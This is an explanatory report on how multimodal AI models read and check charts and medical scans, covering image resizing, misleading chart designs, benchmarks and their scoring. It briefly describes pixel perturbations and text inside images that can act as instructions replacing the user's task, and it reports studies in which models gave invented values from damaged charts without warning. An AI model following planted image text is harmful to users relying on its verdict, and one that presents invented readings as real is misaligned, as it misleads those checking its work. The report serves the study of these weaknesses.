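# Integrity of visual evidence when AI systems assess charts, plots and scans

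## What does it take for an AI system to check a figure?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People increasingly ask such models whether a figure is reliable. A figure here means any picture offered as evidence, from a bar chart to a CT scan. In science, journals and conferences use AI tools to screen the images in submitted papers, and AI now writes some conference reviews. In medicine, models describe scans and draft findings, although OpenAI calls its general models unsuitable for CT scans and Anthropic's *Vision*, a developer guide to its Claude models, gives a similar warning. In finance, AI readings of charts inform investment decisions and risk assessments.

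### From measurement to action

The picture is one stage in a chain that runs from measurements to a decision. Take a hypothetical trial of a blood-pressure drug. Nurses measure the patients, someone enters the readings in a table, and a researcher averages them and draws a chart with one line for the drug and one for the placebo. Software saves the chart as an image file. A journal passes the file to a multimodal model, which converts it into an internal representation (long lists of numbers) and returns a verdict on whether the chart shows that the drug works. Based on that verdict, an editor sends the paper out for review or rejects it.

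A badly calibrated instrument corrupts this evidence before any chart exists. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies such failures, drawing on 34 earlier works and 700 real examples. It groups instrument faults with typing errors because in both cases the recorded value is wrong, and anything drawn from it carries the error. A table can also mislead when every entry is right. For example, pooling different groups of patients may reverse a pattern that holds within each group, an effect called Simpson's paradox.

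The next stage is drawing the chart, where the researcher's choice of axis range can make a two-point difference fill the whole height or make it almost invisible. Once the chart is a file, heavy compression can blur small labels, anyone with editing software can move a line, and a screenshot separates the chart from its data table. The model may then lose fine detail when it processes the image. Even if it keeps the detail, it may misjudge what the detail means for the question, or rely on the caption instead of the plotted line.

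These problems can be worse when an AI system acts on its reading of a chart. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. The agent looked at a chart on a dashboard, chose an option in a form and submitted it. Misleading charts cut the rate of correct submissions by more than 34 percentage points on average. An editor who receives a written verdict can go back to the chart, but someone who receives only the submitted form may never learn that a chart was involved.

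Errors carry through the steps from data to chart, and they are rarely visible in later steps. A well-made chart of a mistyped table looks like any other well-made chart. In *Misinformed by Visualization*, Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022) sorted 74 kinds of problem into five stages of chart-making and pointed out that nobody can spot manipulated data from the image alone, without knowing the context. A checker who receives only an image therefore has to trust that the earliest steps were done correctly.

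### How a multimodal model takes in an image

An image file is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the general design that turns this grid into an answer. An encoder converts the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a fusion step combines them with the vectors for the text, and an output stage writes the reply.

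Before an AI system checks a figure, it usually resizes the picture, because a larger image takes more computation. According to *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), a study of sensitivity to resolution, early models resized every image to one fixed size, which discarded information before reasoning began. Later models either add close-up tiles to a small overview or accept the image at its original size, up to a limit.

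That limit is often a number of patches, the small squares into which the model divides the image. Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image needs ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ patches, where the brackets mean rounding up. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32. An image can exceed the patch limit and be shrunk even if its width and height are within the pixel limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under the 1,568-pixel limit for the company's older models, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches and the limit is 1,568 patches, so the model receives a smaller version of the page.

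| Image sent | Model and setting | Image the model works on |
|---|---|---|
| 1,075 × 1,520 (A4 scan) | Claude, standard resolution | 924 × 1,307 |
| 3,840 × 2,160 | Claude, standard resolution | 1,456 × 819 |
| 3,840 × 2,160 | Claude, high resolution | 2,576 × 1,449 |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 1,600 × 1,600 |

Shrinking an image can change how a chart's lines look. Suppose the trial's chart is 1,600 pixels wide, the placebo line is black and 2 pixels thick, and a processing step halves the image to 800 pixels. A simple way to halve an image is to replace each block of two by two pixels with its average. If a vertical stretch of the line fits exactly within one column of blocks, it comes out 1 pixel thick and still black. If it straddles two columns, it comes out 2 pixels thick and grey. A line that was originally 1 pixel thick, perhaps a gridline or an error bar, ends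 up at half strength wherever it falls. Fine dots are affected more. Where 1-pixel dots alternate with 1-pixel gaps, averaging produces an even grey, so a dotted line becomes a pale solid one, which matters if the legend uses dots to distinguish drug from placebo.

Whether such a loss occurs depends on the settings. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, does not shrink a chart of this size by default. At its "low" detail setting, the same chart shrinks to 512 pixels across, and our 2-pixel line becomes about two thirds of a pixel wide. The person who reads the verdict may not know which setting the software used.

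After resizing the image, the system encodes it. The AllSpark Team (2026) analysed the encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model in *ResVision*. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector. Its layers then update each vector using information from the others, and a last step merges each two-by-two group of neighbouring vectors into one visual token, a single vector that represents a 32-by-32-pixel region. The language model processes these visual tokens together with the tokens for the question.

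Converting an image into tokens weakens fine detail. Two patterns of narrow stripes produced nearly identical tokens, even though one was dark exactly where the other was light. In one photograph, a shoe had four plainly visible white stripes. The model counted three when the stripes fell across two tokens at the original size, and four when the team enlarged the photograph so that the stripes spread over eight tokens.

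Enlarging a picture adds no information, so if a model can read a detail only after enlargement, the original pixels were sufficient. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this is in three smaller open models. Among errors that a close-up of the right region would fix, enlarging only the pixels the model had already received fixed 47 to 73%, even where the first look had 17 times fewer pixels than the source. The researchers chose the regions for the model, so these figures don't measure whether it can find where to look. Still, a missed detail is weak evidence that the file was too coarse, and sending a sharper one will not always help.

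### Four ways to mislead the check

A figure can lose detail without anyone interfering with it, but other failures start with something a person did to the figure or put next to it, though not always with bad intent.

A misleader is a design feature, such as a truncated axis, that leads readers to a wrong conclusion even though the plotted data are correct. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) shows two line charts of the same rising data, one with its vertical axis upside down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a moderate increase for the upright chart and a moderate decrease for the inverted one. A careful person can usually notice the problem by reading the axis labels. Some misleaders come from honest constraints. Lo and colleagues mention designers whose source data split people into uneven age groups, which makes even bars hard to draw.

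A pixel perturbation is a small change to pixel values, chosen to alter a model's output and hard for a person to see. The perturbation budget limits the size of the change. Often it is a maximum amount ε for the change δ to each pixel value, so that |δ| ≤ ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 4 allows a value of 200 to become any value from 196 to 204. The plotted data stay true, and a person reads the same chart as before, so looking carefully does not protect against the attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026), the changes to medical images were invisible at normal scale, and the printed illustrations amplify them fifty times.

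Text can mislead an AI system whether it appears inside an image or beside it. Multimodal models treat text in an image as evidence about its content, and *QuISE* (2026), a proposed defence, cites earlier experiments in which models followed a written label over what the picture showed. Text in an image can also act as an instruction that replaces the user's task. A caption or accompanying report may also contradict the image. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) pairs genuine charts with text reports that support a different answer to the same question. In all these cases, the plotted data can be accurate even though the text is false. A person who reads everything will normally notice the conflict, but faint or tiny text is easy to overlook.

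An image may be unreliable evidence because someone edited a real image or because a model generated all of it. An edited scan may show a growth that the scanner never recorded, and a generated scan does not show a real patient. A careful person may notice a clumsy edit, but detecting a good one can require image forensics, which means examining an image for signs of duplication, editing or generation. A general-purpose model is a poor substitute for forensics, and Anthropic tells users not to rely on Claude to detect fake images. A generated image is not necessarily deceptive, however. In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) accept synthetic material in a patient simulation but object when someone presents it as a genuine record.

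### Authentic, fair, and enough for the claim

People often confuse three separate questions about a figure: whether the image is authentic, whether it represents its data fairly, and whether it supports the claim.

Authenticity concerns where an image came from and whether anyone changed it along the way. Provenance is a checkable record of that history. Some of the record may be stored in the file as metadata, such as the date or the device, but neither Claude nor OpenAI's models receive metadata with an image. A model that gets only pixels can look for visible traces of tampering but cannot read the record, so other software has to do that.

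Fair representation concerns how the data in the table are drawn. An AI-made copy of the trial's chart could match the table at every point and still not be the researchers' own figure. Genuine, unaltered charts also often have an axis that exaggerates the result.

In many real cases, the chart does not support the claim made from it. The Visualization Design Lab's *How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023) summarises a study of 10,000 Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19. Among posts that drew a conclusion from their chart, 84% relied on faulty reasoning, and only 11% of those faulty posts broke common design rules. Most of the misleading charts were screenshots from government agencies or data websites. One user compared highly vaccinated Iceland with barely vaccinated Nigeria, saw far more recorded cases in Iceland, and suggested that the vaccines did not work. Iceland was testing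 at roughly 200 times the rate, which no one could have learned from the chart itself. The percentages may be quite different for journal articles or annual reports, but a sound chart can accompany a faulty argument there too.

Automated detectors tend to make only some of these checks. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) presents a collection of real charts for testing them, but leaves out "reasoning misleaders", which break no design rule and deceive only alongside a particular claim. A high score on that collection therefore reflects only how well a detector finds charts that break design rules. Medicine also needs to separate the claim from the image, since a wrong diagnosis can accompany a genuine scan. Baydili and colleagues want one check for the accuracy of what someone says about a patient, another for the integrity of the images and reports, and a third for the identity of the source.

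### Measuring a check

Models also make mistakes on honest charts, so a wrong answer on a misleading chart does not show that the design caused the error. In a paired test, a model answers the same question about an honest and an altered version of one figure, so any difference in its answers comes from the alteration. Mahbub and colleagues draw both versions from the same data and change only one thing. Li and colleagues also keep the web page, the available choices and the scoring constant.

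Comparing a model's answers on each pair of honest and altered charts gives more information than comparing its average scores. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on the honest charts and 60 on the altered versions, a drop of 20 points. It may have kept only 56 of its original 80 correct answers and gained 4 on questions it had answered wrongly before. In that case, it lost 24 of the 80 correct answers, or 30%, on the altered charts. Some of those losses may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Running the honest version twice gives an estimate of how many.

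For a check that sorts images into bad and good, two shares matter:

- Sensitivity = bad images flagged ÷ all bad images
- Specificity = good images passed ÷ all good images

Sensitivity or specificity alone is easy to inflate. A program that flags every image has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Even when both are high, most flags can be wrong if bad images are rare. If a journal receives 1,000 images, 20 of them bad, and uses a check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the check will flag 18 of the bad images and 49 of the 980 good ones. Nearly three out of four flagged images will be good. "Bad" also needs a definition before anyone counts, because an image with a misleading axis is bad for a check of fair drawing but good for a check of authenticity.

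## How well do models read honest charts?

Paired tests start from honest charts, so it matters how often a model reads those correctly. Researchers estimate this with benchmarks, fixed collections of charts with questions and reference answers. The strongest models of 2026 score around 90% on several of them. Scores depend on which charts and questions a benchmark contains and how generously answers are marked, so a 90% score does not mean a model has a 90% chance of reading an editor's or analyst's own chart correctly.

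### The charts and the questions

PlotQA, from 2020, is the largest of the well-known collections, with 28.9 million question–answer pairs on 224,377 plots. Its questions follow templates, which limits the reasoning they require, as Shin, Sampson and colleagues point out in *Losing the Plot* (2025). A program drew the plots from public statistics, and *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) lists World Bank Open Data and the Global Terrorism Database among the sources. ChartQA, from 2022, uses charts already published by organisations including Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Some of its 2,500 test questions need a single value from the chart, and others need a comparison or a short calculation.

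Later collections are harder. CharXiv (2024) has 2,323 charts from scientific preprints in eight fields. Its descriptive questions cover a chart's basic elements, while its reasoning questions require combining several parts. ChartQAPro (2025) has 1,948 questions on 1,341 charts from 157 sources, including infographics and dashboards. Some questions cannot be answered from the chart, and the right response is to say so.

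*ChartMuseum* (2025) contains 1,162 expert-written questions on charts from 184 sources. Many involve comparing marks without printed values or following the path of a line. The paper also uses synthetic charts that nobody could solve by reading text alone. As these charts became visually more complex, the models' scores fell sharply while people's held up. *EncQA* (2025) also uses synthetic charts, and varies whether position, length, area, colour or shape carries the values to show which of these a model reads badly.

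Reference answers can be wrong too. The data company Surge AI suspects that many of models' remaining misses on older benchmarks come from errors in the answer key. *PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) avoids this by computing the correct answers from the known parameters used to draw its 450 engineering plots. It also scores intermediate readings, which helps show where a model went wrong.

### Marking to within 5%

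Researchers usually mark PlotQA and ChartQA by relaxed accuracy. A numerical answer passes if

|answer − true value| ≤ 0.05 × |true value|

For a true value of 200, any answer from 190 to 210 passes. Some tolerance is reasonable, since nobody can read an unlabelled bar to the last digit. Answers in words must match exactly.

The tolerance can still hide an error that reverses the conclusion. Suppose the chart from the hypothetical blood-pressure trial shows the drug group's average falling from 150 to 144, a drop of 4%. Relaxed accuracy accepts 142.5 to 157.5 for the first value and 136.8 to 151.2 for the second. A model that reads both points as 150 gets full marks on both questions, yet would report to the editor that the drug had no effect. A model that reads them as 146 and 148 also gets full marks, but would report a rise. The error lowers the score only if a question asks for the change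 itself, where the accepted range around 6 is 5.7 to 6.3.

A percentage tolerance also doesn't match how precisely people can read a particular chart. In Chartography, Surge AI's own benchmark, experts set an acceptable range for each question. One growth chart gives 100.5 cm as the median height of a four-year-old girl, and the experts accept 100 to 101 cm. A 5% rule would accept anything from about 95.5 to 105.5 cm. For a contour map of wind speeds, Surge AI gives the example of a correct answer near 150 mph, with 140 to 150 accepted. Judged against that range, a 5% rule would wrongly reject 141 and accept 155. Dates need an exception, because a literal 5% rule would accept 1919 when the true year is 2020.

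Some benchmarks use another language model to grade answers. When Anthropic ran CharXiv and ChartMuseum in June 2026, it graded the answers with its own Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the usual OpenAI models. Small differences between companies' published scores may therefore come from differences in grading.

### Scores in 2026

Some of the most recent scores come from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside a model. The table combines Anthropic's June 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5 with its September results for Claude Fable 5.1. "With tools" means the model could crop the image and run code on the file.

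| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQAPro | Claude Mythos 5 | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| ChartMuseum | Claude Mythos 5 | 85.9% | 93.2% |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

Neither card gives a score for PlotQA, ChartQA or EncQA. Surge AI regards ChartQA as largely solved since the 2024 generation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a new ChartQA score would be a poor measure of progress.

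Chartography has 100 tasks on charts that professionals use, such as survival curves, wind roses and candlestick charts of share prices. When Surge AI introduced it in 2026, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. Surge AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that older tests are too easy for current models, but Anthropic's results without tools are similarly low.

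Tools roughly double Fable 5.1's score on Chartography, probably because they let a model measure instead of estimate. For example, if the trial's chart has gridlines for 140 and 160 at pixel rows 400 and 300, and the drug line ends at row 380, then the line has covered 20 of the 100 rows between the gridlines, and its value is 140 + 20 × 20/100 = 144. A few lines of code can do this far more reliably than estimating by eye. On ChartQAPro, tools add only 1.3 points. Its questions include hypothetical and conversational ones, for which finer measurement may not help much.

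Chartography scores rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. An earlier version of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which also ranks models on the company's other tests, put Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.3%. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 90.7% and Opus 5.5 second with 89.6%. Newer models don't account for all of the rise, because Opus 5.5 gained 23 points and GPT-6 Astra almost 18 under the same names. This suggests that Surge AI changed the test conditions, most likely by allowing tools. The top six models in the November ranking are within about four points of each other, or four tasks out of 100, so their order means little.

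How far users can rely on a model's reading depends heavily on whether their software lets the model run code on the image. A score of 86% obtained with tools doesn't show how accurate the model will be in a service that passes it the picture once and returns the first answer.

Surge AI's account of the errors made at launch includes a Sankey diagram, where the width of each band represents a quantity. Every model found the largest flow into one sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. Elsewhere, models followed the correct curve but read its peak two gridlines too low. Longer reasoning often carried the first misreading forward instead of correcting it. The explanations could look persuasive because most steps were right, so a person checking an answer has to compare the stated values with the chart, because checking only the logic will miss the faulty reading.

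Models made some errors because they didn't know how professionals use a chart. In one task, they had to size a stone apron that protects the ground below a drainage pipe. The flow was lower than the range plotted for that pipe. Standard practice is to use the lowest plotted value, but most models extended the curve beyond the chart.

### What a high score leaves untested

Many ChartQA charts print the value on each bar or slice, so a model can answer by reading the number without judging the size of the bar or slice. That is useful in an office, but success on these charts is weak evidence that the model can read charts without printed values, which are common in scientific papers, or that it would notice a bar drawn at the wrong height for its label.

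A model may also have seen a public chart, its underlying data or even the benchmark question during training. Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models, compared scores on the original CharXiv with scores on its own held-out extension, whose questions developers should not have had for training. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original and 82.7% on the extension, Qwen 3.8-Max scored 94.1% and 82.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% and 82.9%. Memorisation could explain these drops of 9 to 12 points, but so could harder questions in the extension. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores was 2.5 points on the original and 0.2 points on the extension.

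Memorisation is a particular concern when a model is used to check a figure. If someone raises one bar in a well-known Pew chart, a model that remembers the published number may report that number and miss the change. A benchmark made only of genuine charts would count such recall as successful reading.

Most benchmark questions also concern what a chart shows, such as which line is higher or what a value was in a given year, rather than whether the evidence is sound. A model could report every value in the trial's chart correctly without noticing that the error bars are missing or that the chart leaves out the patients who dropped out. ChartQAPro comes closer to testing this with its unanswerable and fact-checking questions, since a checker must also recognise when a chart doesn't settle a claim. Mythos 5 had its lowest score in June on ChartQAPro, but a single overall score can't show whether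 those questions were the reason.

A real document, such as an annual report or a paper, usually has more than one chart, too. *LongChart VQA* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains sets that average 6.5 images and 31.2 questions, and some questions require combining information from several charts. Across ten models, accuracy fell as the questions required more computation.

### Blurred, faded and covered charts

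Most of these collections use clean image files, but a chart that reaches a checker may be a photograph of a page or a scan of a photocopy. Damage from photographing, copying or scanning is accidental, unlike a pixel perturbation.

Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, applied ten kinds of visual damage to ChartQA charts. They simulated poor focus, camera shake, warped paper, a shifted or rotated page, ink that had spread and ink that had thinned. They also added obstacles, fading, speckle and background texture. Each type had ten strengths, and 42 people helped to choose three of them. Participants started with the most damaged version and moved to milder ones until they found the chart readable, then answered a question about it. The researchers set the levels as follows:

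- Easy: the strongest damage at which at least 90% of participants had answered correctly, counting down from the worst version
- Middle: the strength at which the largest number of people succeeded
- Hard: the strongest damage at which at least one person succeeded

The models date from 2023 to 2025. The table gives relaxed accuracy for four of them, averaged over the types of damage.

| Model | Undamaged | Easy | Middle | Hard |
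|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 87.84% | 85.51% | 75.24% | 49.89% |
| InternVL2-8B (2024) | 85.08% | 80.99% | 67.83% | 38.68% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 72.48% | 69.88% | 62.39% | 45.51% |
| Janus-Pro-7B (2025) | 60.04% | 50.33% | 38.90% | 25.62% |

Only four participants gave a correct answer for warping at the hard level, so the models' steep fall there does not show that they are worse than people. The easy level is more informative because most people could still read the charts. Losses at that level range from 2.33 points for Qwen2.5-VL to nearly 10 for Janus-Pro. (The paper's text puts the minimum loss at 4%, but its results include smaller ones.) Relaxed accuracy may also understate the harm, since a model that reads a blurred bar 4% too low is still marked correct.

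Moured and colleagues also combine the results into one robustness score. With A as the accuracy on undamaged charts and Aₓ as the accuracy at damage level x, both as fractions, they average this quantity over the levels:

1 − (1 − Aₓ) / ((Aₓ/A)² + 1/A)

The score is described as running from 0 for complete failure to 1 for no loss, but the formula does not produce that range. If a model gets every damaged chart wrong, Aₓ is 0 and the score is 1 − A, which would be 0.12 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.40 for the less accurate Janus-Pro. With no loss, their scores would be 0.94 and 0.85. The plain accuracies are a safer basis for comparing models.

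Shin and colleagues built CHART NOISe to study how models behave when they can't read a chart properly. Their questions follow a format from Korea's university entrance exam, where candidates must find the one false statement about a chart. This is closer to checking than most benchmark questions are. On 100 undamaged charts from ChartQAPro, GPT-4o answered 70 correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 76 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 88. All three models date from 2024 or 2025.

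Under strong defocus blur, correct answers fell to 54, 51 and 50. JPEG compression, which is common in saved images, did much less harm to Claude and Gemini, which gave 75 and 85 correct answers. For three of the ten damage types, Claude and Gemini have identical results under strong damage, including the number of complaints about image quality, so those entries may contain a copying error.

The researchers also counted how often a model asked for clarification or mentioned that the image was poor. Under strong motion blur, Claude did so in 25 cases and got 45 answers right, so at least 30 of its wrong answers had no warning. Gemini got 77 right but gave no warnings, even for its 23 errors. A user who wants the most correct answers would prefer Gemini here, though Claude's warnings have some value for a user who can request a better scan. Outside the blur tests, the models seldom mentioned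 a problem, even when people could no longer make out the chart.

Covering part of the chart had a similar effect. Shin and colleagues hid at most 7% of each image. When they covered important regions such as axis labels and legends, GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 70 to 60, Claude's from 76 to 65 and Gemini's from 88 to 76. Covering a similar area at random usually lowered scores less. The models often answered from what remained without mentioning the missing region. Their explanations included invented values, misread trends and confusion between items in the chart, and these errors became more frequent as damage increased. Invented values are especially hard for a checker to spot because they can look as specific as values the model really read.

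Newer tests have begun to include poor images. In August 2026, Xiao and colleagues examined how image perturbations affected their ten models. *ChartArena* (2026), a benchmark for converting charts into structured data, includes photographs of hand-drawn charts. The CHAOS and CHART NOISe figures do not cover the models in use in late 2026. Those models may cope better, particularly if they can crop and enlarge an image, but no processing can recover a label that is completely covered.

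Part of the problem can be addressed without changing the model. Shin and colleagues found that an automatic image-quality score fell consistently as they increased the damage. They suggest using such a score to filter charts before they reach a model, with a separate detector for covered regions. The threshold would need tuning on charts, but a program could then return a blurred scan and ask for a better copy.

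## How do accurate but misleading charts deceive models?

Research on misleading charts began with human readers. Darrell Huff collected examples from newspapers in *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954), and Edward Tufte proposed in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983) that the size of a mark should be proportional to the number it stands for. In 2015, Anshul Pandey and colleagues tested common distortions on readers. According to Das and Mueller's *MisVisFix* (2025), they found that even a subtle choice such as a truncated axis significantly altered how people interpreted the data.

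Lo and colleagues built their list of 74 problems mainly from charts that people online had called misleading or badly made. They collected 129,125 images, looked through 6,500 and found problems in 1,143. Truncated axes were the most common, followed by 3D effects, missing titles and dual axes. Inverted axes, which researchers often study, appeared only 19 times, and 11 of those images showed the same chart of gun deaths in Florida. This method misses problems that readers don't notice. The team found a single complaint about colours that colour-blind readers confuse, although charts with that fault are common. *I Came Across a Junk* (Lan and Liu, 2024) later listed 76 flaws. Half of them distort the message, while the rest leave readers uninformed or put them off.

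### The lie factor

Tufte turned his rule into a measure:

lie factor = size of the effect in the graphic ÷ size of the effect in the data

Suppose a bar chart shows values of 50 and 55 on an axis that starts at 45. The bars stand 5 and 10 units high. The second value is 10% larger than the first, but its bar is 100% taller, so the lie factor is 100 ÷ 10 = 10. For any two bars, if x is the first value and b is the value where the axis starts, the lie factor is

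x / (x − b)

The second value cancels out, so the distortion depends only on the first value and where the axis starts. An axis that starts at zero has a lie factor of 1, meaning no distortion. If the first value is 50, the lie factor is 5 for an axis starting at 40 and 50 for one starting at 49. If the blood-pressure trial's averages of 150 and 144 appeared as bars on an axis starting at 140, the lie factor would be 15, and a 4% fall would look like a 60% fall.

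The measure suits bar charts better than other charts. Lo and colleagues point out that it does not cover inverted axes, where the marks can have the right proportions but run the wrong way. Logarithmic scales and flat world maps also fail it, although they break proportion for good reasons. Line charts are disputed because a line shows values by position, not length. Lo's team had to discuss whether a truncated axis on a line chart was a fault.

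### How the common designs mislead

An inverted axis puts small numbers at the top, so a rising series slopes downward. In the Florida chart, an increase in gun deaths looks like a decrease. Rankings are an exception, since readers expect first place at the top.

A dual-axis chart puts two scales on one chart. Suppose a company's sales grow from 100 to 110 while complaints grow from 10 to 50. If the left axis runs from 100 to 110 and the right axis from 10 to 50, both lines climb from the bottom left corner to the top right, and growth of 10% looks the same as fivefold growth. Designers often use two axes because the series with smaller numbers can be almost invisible on a shared scale.

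Stretching a line chart vertically makes a trend look steeper, and squashing it makes the trend look flatter, even though every tick mark stays correct. Tilting a pie chart into 3D enlarges the slices at the front.

Bubble charts mislead when the radius is proportional to the value. Doubling the value then quadruples the bubble's area, so an increase of 100% looks like one of 300% and the lie factor is 3. Making the area proportional avoids this exaggeration, but people still misjudge areas. Lo and colleagues cite a law of perception that apparent size is roughly proportional to the true area to the power 0.7, so a bubble with twice the area looks only about 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6 times as large.

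Bad colour scales do the most harm on maps. Rainbow colours have no obvious order, so a reader must keep checking the legend to see which of two regions has the higher value. Nearly identical shades hide real differences. On an election map with only two colours, a region that split 50.1% to 49.9% looks the same as one won by a landslide.

Changing the order of the data can also mislead. In 2020, Georgia's public health department released a bar chart that arranged COVID-19 case counts from largest to smallest instead of by date, which falsely suggested that cases were falling. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this chart as an example.

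### How older models compare with people

In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models from 2023 and 2024 questions about 143 misleading charts and 124 non-misleading ones. Most of the misleading charts came from CALVI and CHARTOM, which use invented data and were designed to test people. The other 42 were real charts from Lo's collection.

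On the misleading charts, the models' average accuracy was 26.4%. Random answers would have scored 25.6%. Accuracy on the honest charts was 23.8 points higher on average. Earlier studies had given CALVI and CHARTOM to people, which allows a comparison:

| Test | People, honest charts | People, misleading charts | Models, honest charts | Models, misleading charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% | 52% | 24% |
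| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% | 48% | 22% |

People scored higher than these models in every column, which suggests the models were worse at reading charts in general. People lost more points on the misleading charts, about 40 against 26 to 28 for the models, but both groups lost roughly half of their honest-chart score.

CHARTOM gives the cleaner evidence because it pairs an honest and a misleading chart for each question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.3% on the honest charts to 23.2% on the misleading ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 62.5% to 37.5%.

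The models did better on the real charts, averaging 34.7%, but part of that may be memory. On 22 questions that Tonglet and colleagues identified as answerable from general knowledge, GPT-4o got 77% right with the chart and 50% without it. Remembered facts can help a model answer correctly when a misleading chart shows old public data, but not when it shows the results of a new drug trial.

People and models find different designs difficult. On charts that show values as areas, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly and the models 7.4%. Dual axes were harder for people, who scored 16.1%, than for the models, which scored 35.5%. Both groups did badly with 3D effects. The models did relatively well, at 44.4%, when a bar's height didn't match its printed value, probably because they could read the number and ignore the bar. These percentages are rough, since the set includes only five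 area charts and eight with dual axes, but a person and a model checking the same chart may miss different things.

In a second experiment, models viewed four pairs of charts and gave ratings from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). Truncating the axis significantly changed their ratings for a bar chart and a line chart. A disproportionate bubble chart and a 3D pie chart had no significant effect. The average change was about as large as in an earlier study of people. But the experiment included only one or two examples of each design, so the results depend heavily on the particular charts.

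### The same data drawn two ways

Mahbub and colleagues ran a much larger paired test in 2026. Their benchmark, VisDeception, has 100 pairs of charts for each of eight misleading designs, made from ChartQA's data tables. Each question contains no hint that anything might be wrong. It has seven ordered answers, for example from a strong decrease to a strong increase, and a program computes the correct one from the data.

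The researchers measure the harm with a Deception Score:

Deception Score = (1/N) × Σ (|Mᵢ − Gᵢ| − |Oᵢ − Gᵢ|)

N is the number of pairs. For each pair, G is the number of the correct option, O is the model's choice for the honest chart and M is its choice for the misleading one. Suppose the correct option is 3, and the model chooses 4 for the honest chart and 6 for the misleading one. Its error grows from 1 to 3, so this pair contributes 2. A positive average means the misleading designs made the answers worse, and zero means they added no error overall. The highest possible score is 6.

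Subtracting the error on the honest chart from the error on the misleading one keeps ordinary misreadings out of the score, but it can also hide a change in the model's answer. Suppose the correct option is 4, and the model picks 3 on the honest chart and 5 on the misleading one. Its answer has moved two steps, but both errors are one step, so the pair adds nothing to the score.

Some details in the paper conflict. It mentions 1,600 pairs in places, but the counts for the eight designs add up to 800 pairs, or 1,600 images. It gives the number of responses as both 32,000 and 48,000, though ten models, 1,600 images and two set-ups give 32,000. One passage names Claude 3.5 Haiku where the results tables list Claude 4.5 Haiku. The list of tested models includes InternVL, which has no reported results, and leaves out Qwen3-VL 32B, which has results. The scores here come from the results tables,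 and the first column averages them over all ten models.

| Misleading design | Ten models, average | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.85 | 1.97 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
| Chart type unsuited to the data | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| Marks out of proportion, such as bubbles scaled by radius | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Truncated axis | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
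| Bad colour scale | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Stretched or squashed chart | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| Dual axis | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| 3D pie or donut | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Inverted axes cause by far the largest errors. Eight of the ten models score between 1.97 and 2.61 on them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.18 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.39. Mistaking a moderate increase for a moderate decrease is an error of four steps, so a model that did this on half the charts and read the rest correctly would score 2. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study using a first version of the benchmark, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the inversion in 79 of 100 cases. None of the open models in the study did so.

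The overall score weights each design equally, so inverted axes alone account for about half of GPT-4o's score of 0.50 and two thirds of Claude 4.5 Haiku's 0.42. But inverted axes appeared in fewer than 2% of the problem charts that Lo and colleagues found, where truncated axes were the most common problem. Truncated axes have a much smaller effect, but that effect may matter more to someone who checks ordinary business charts.

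A model could also score low because it ignores the charts. Qwen3-VL 2B, the smallest model, scores exactly zero on truncated and dual axes. The researchers report no test statistic for either, which suggests that the model gave the same answer to both charts in every pair, as a model that ignored them would.

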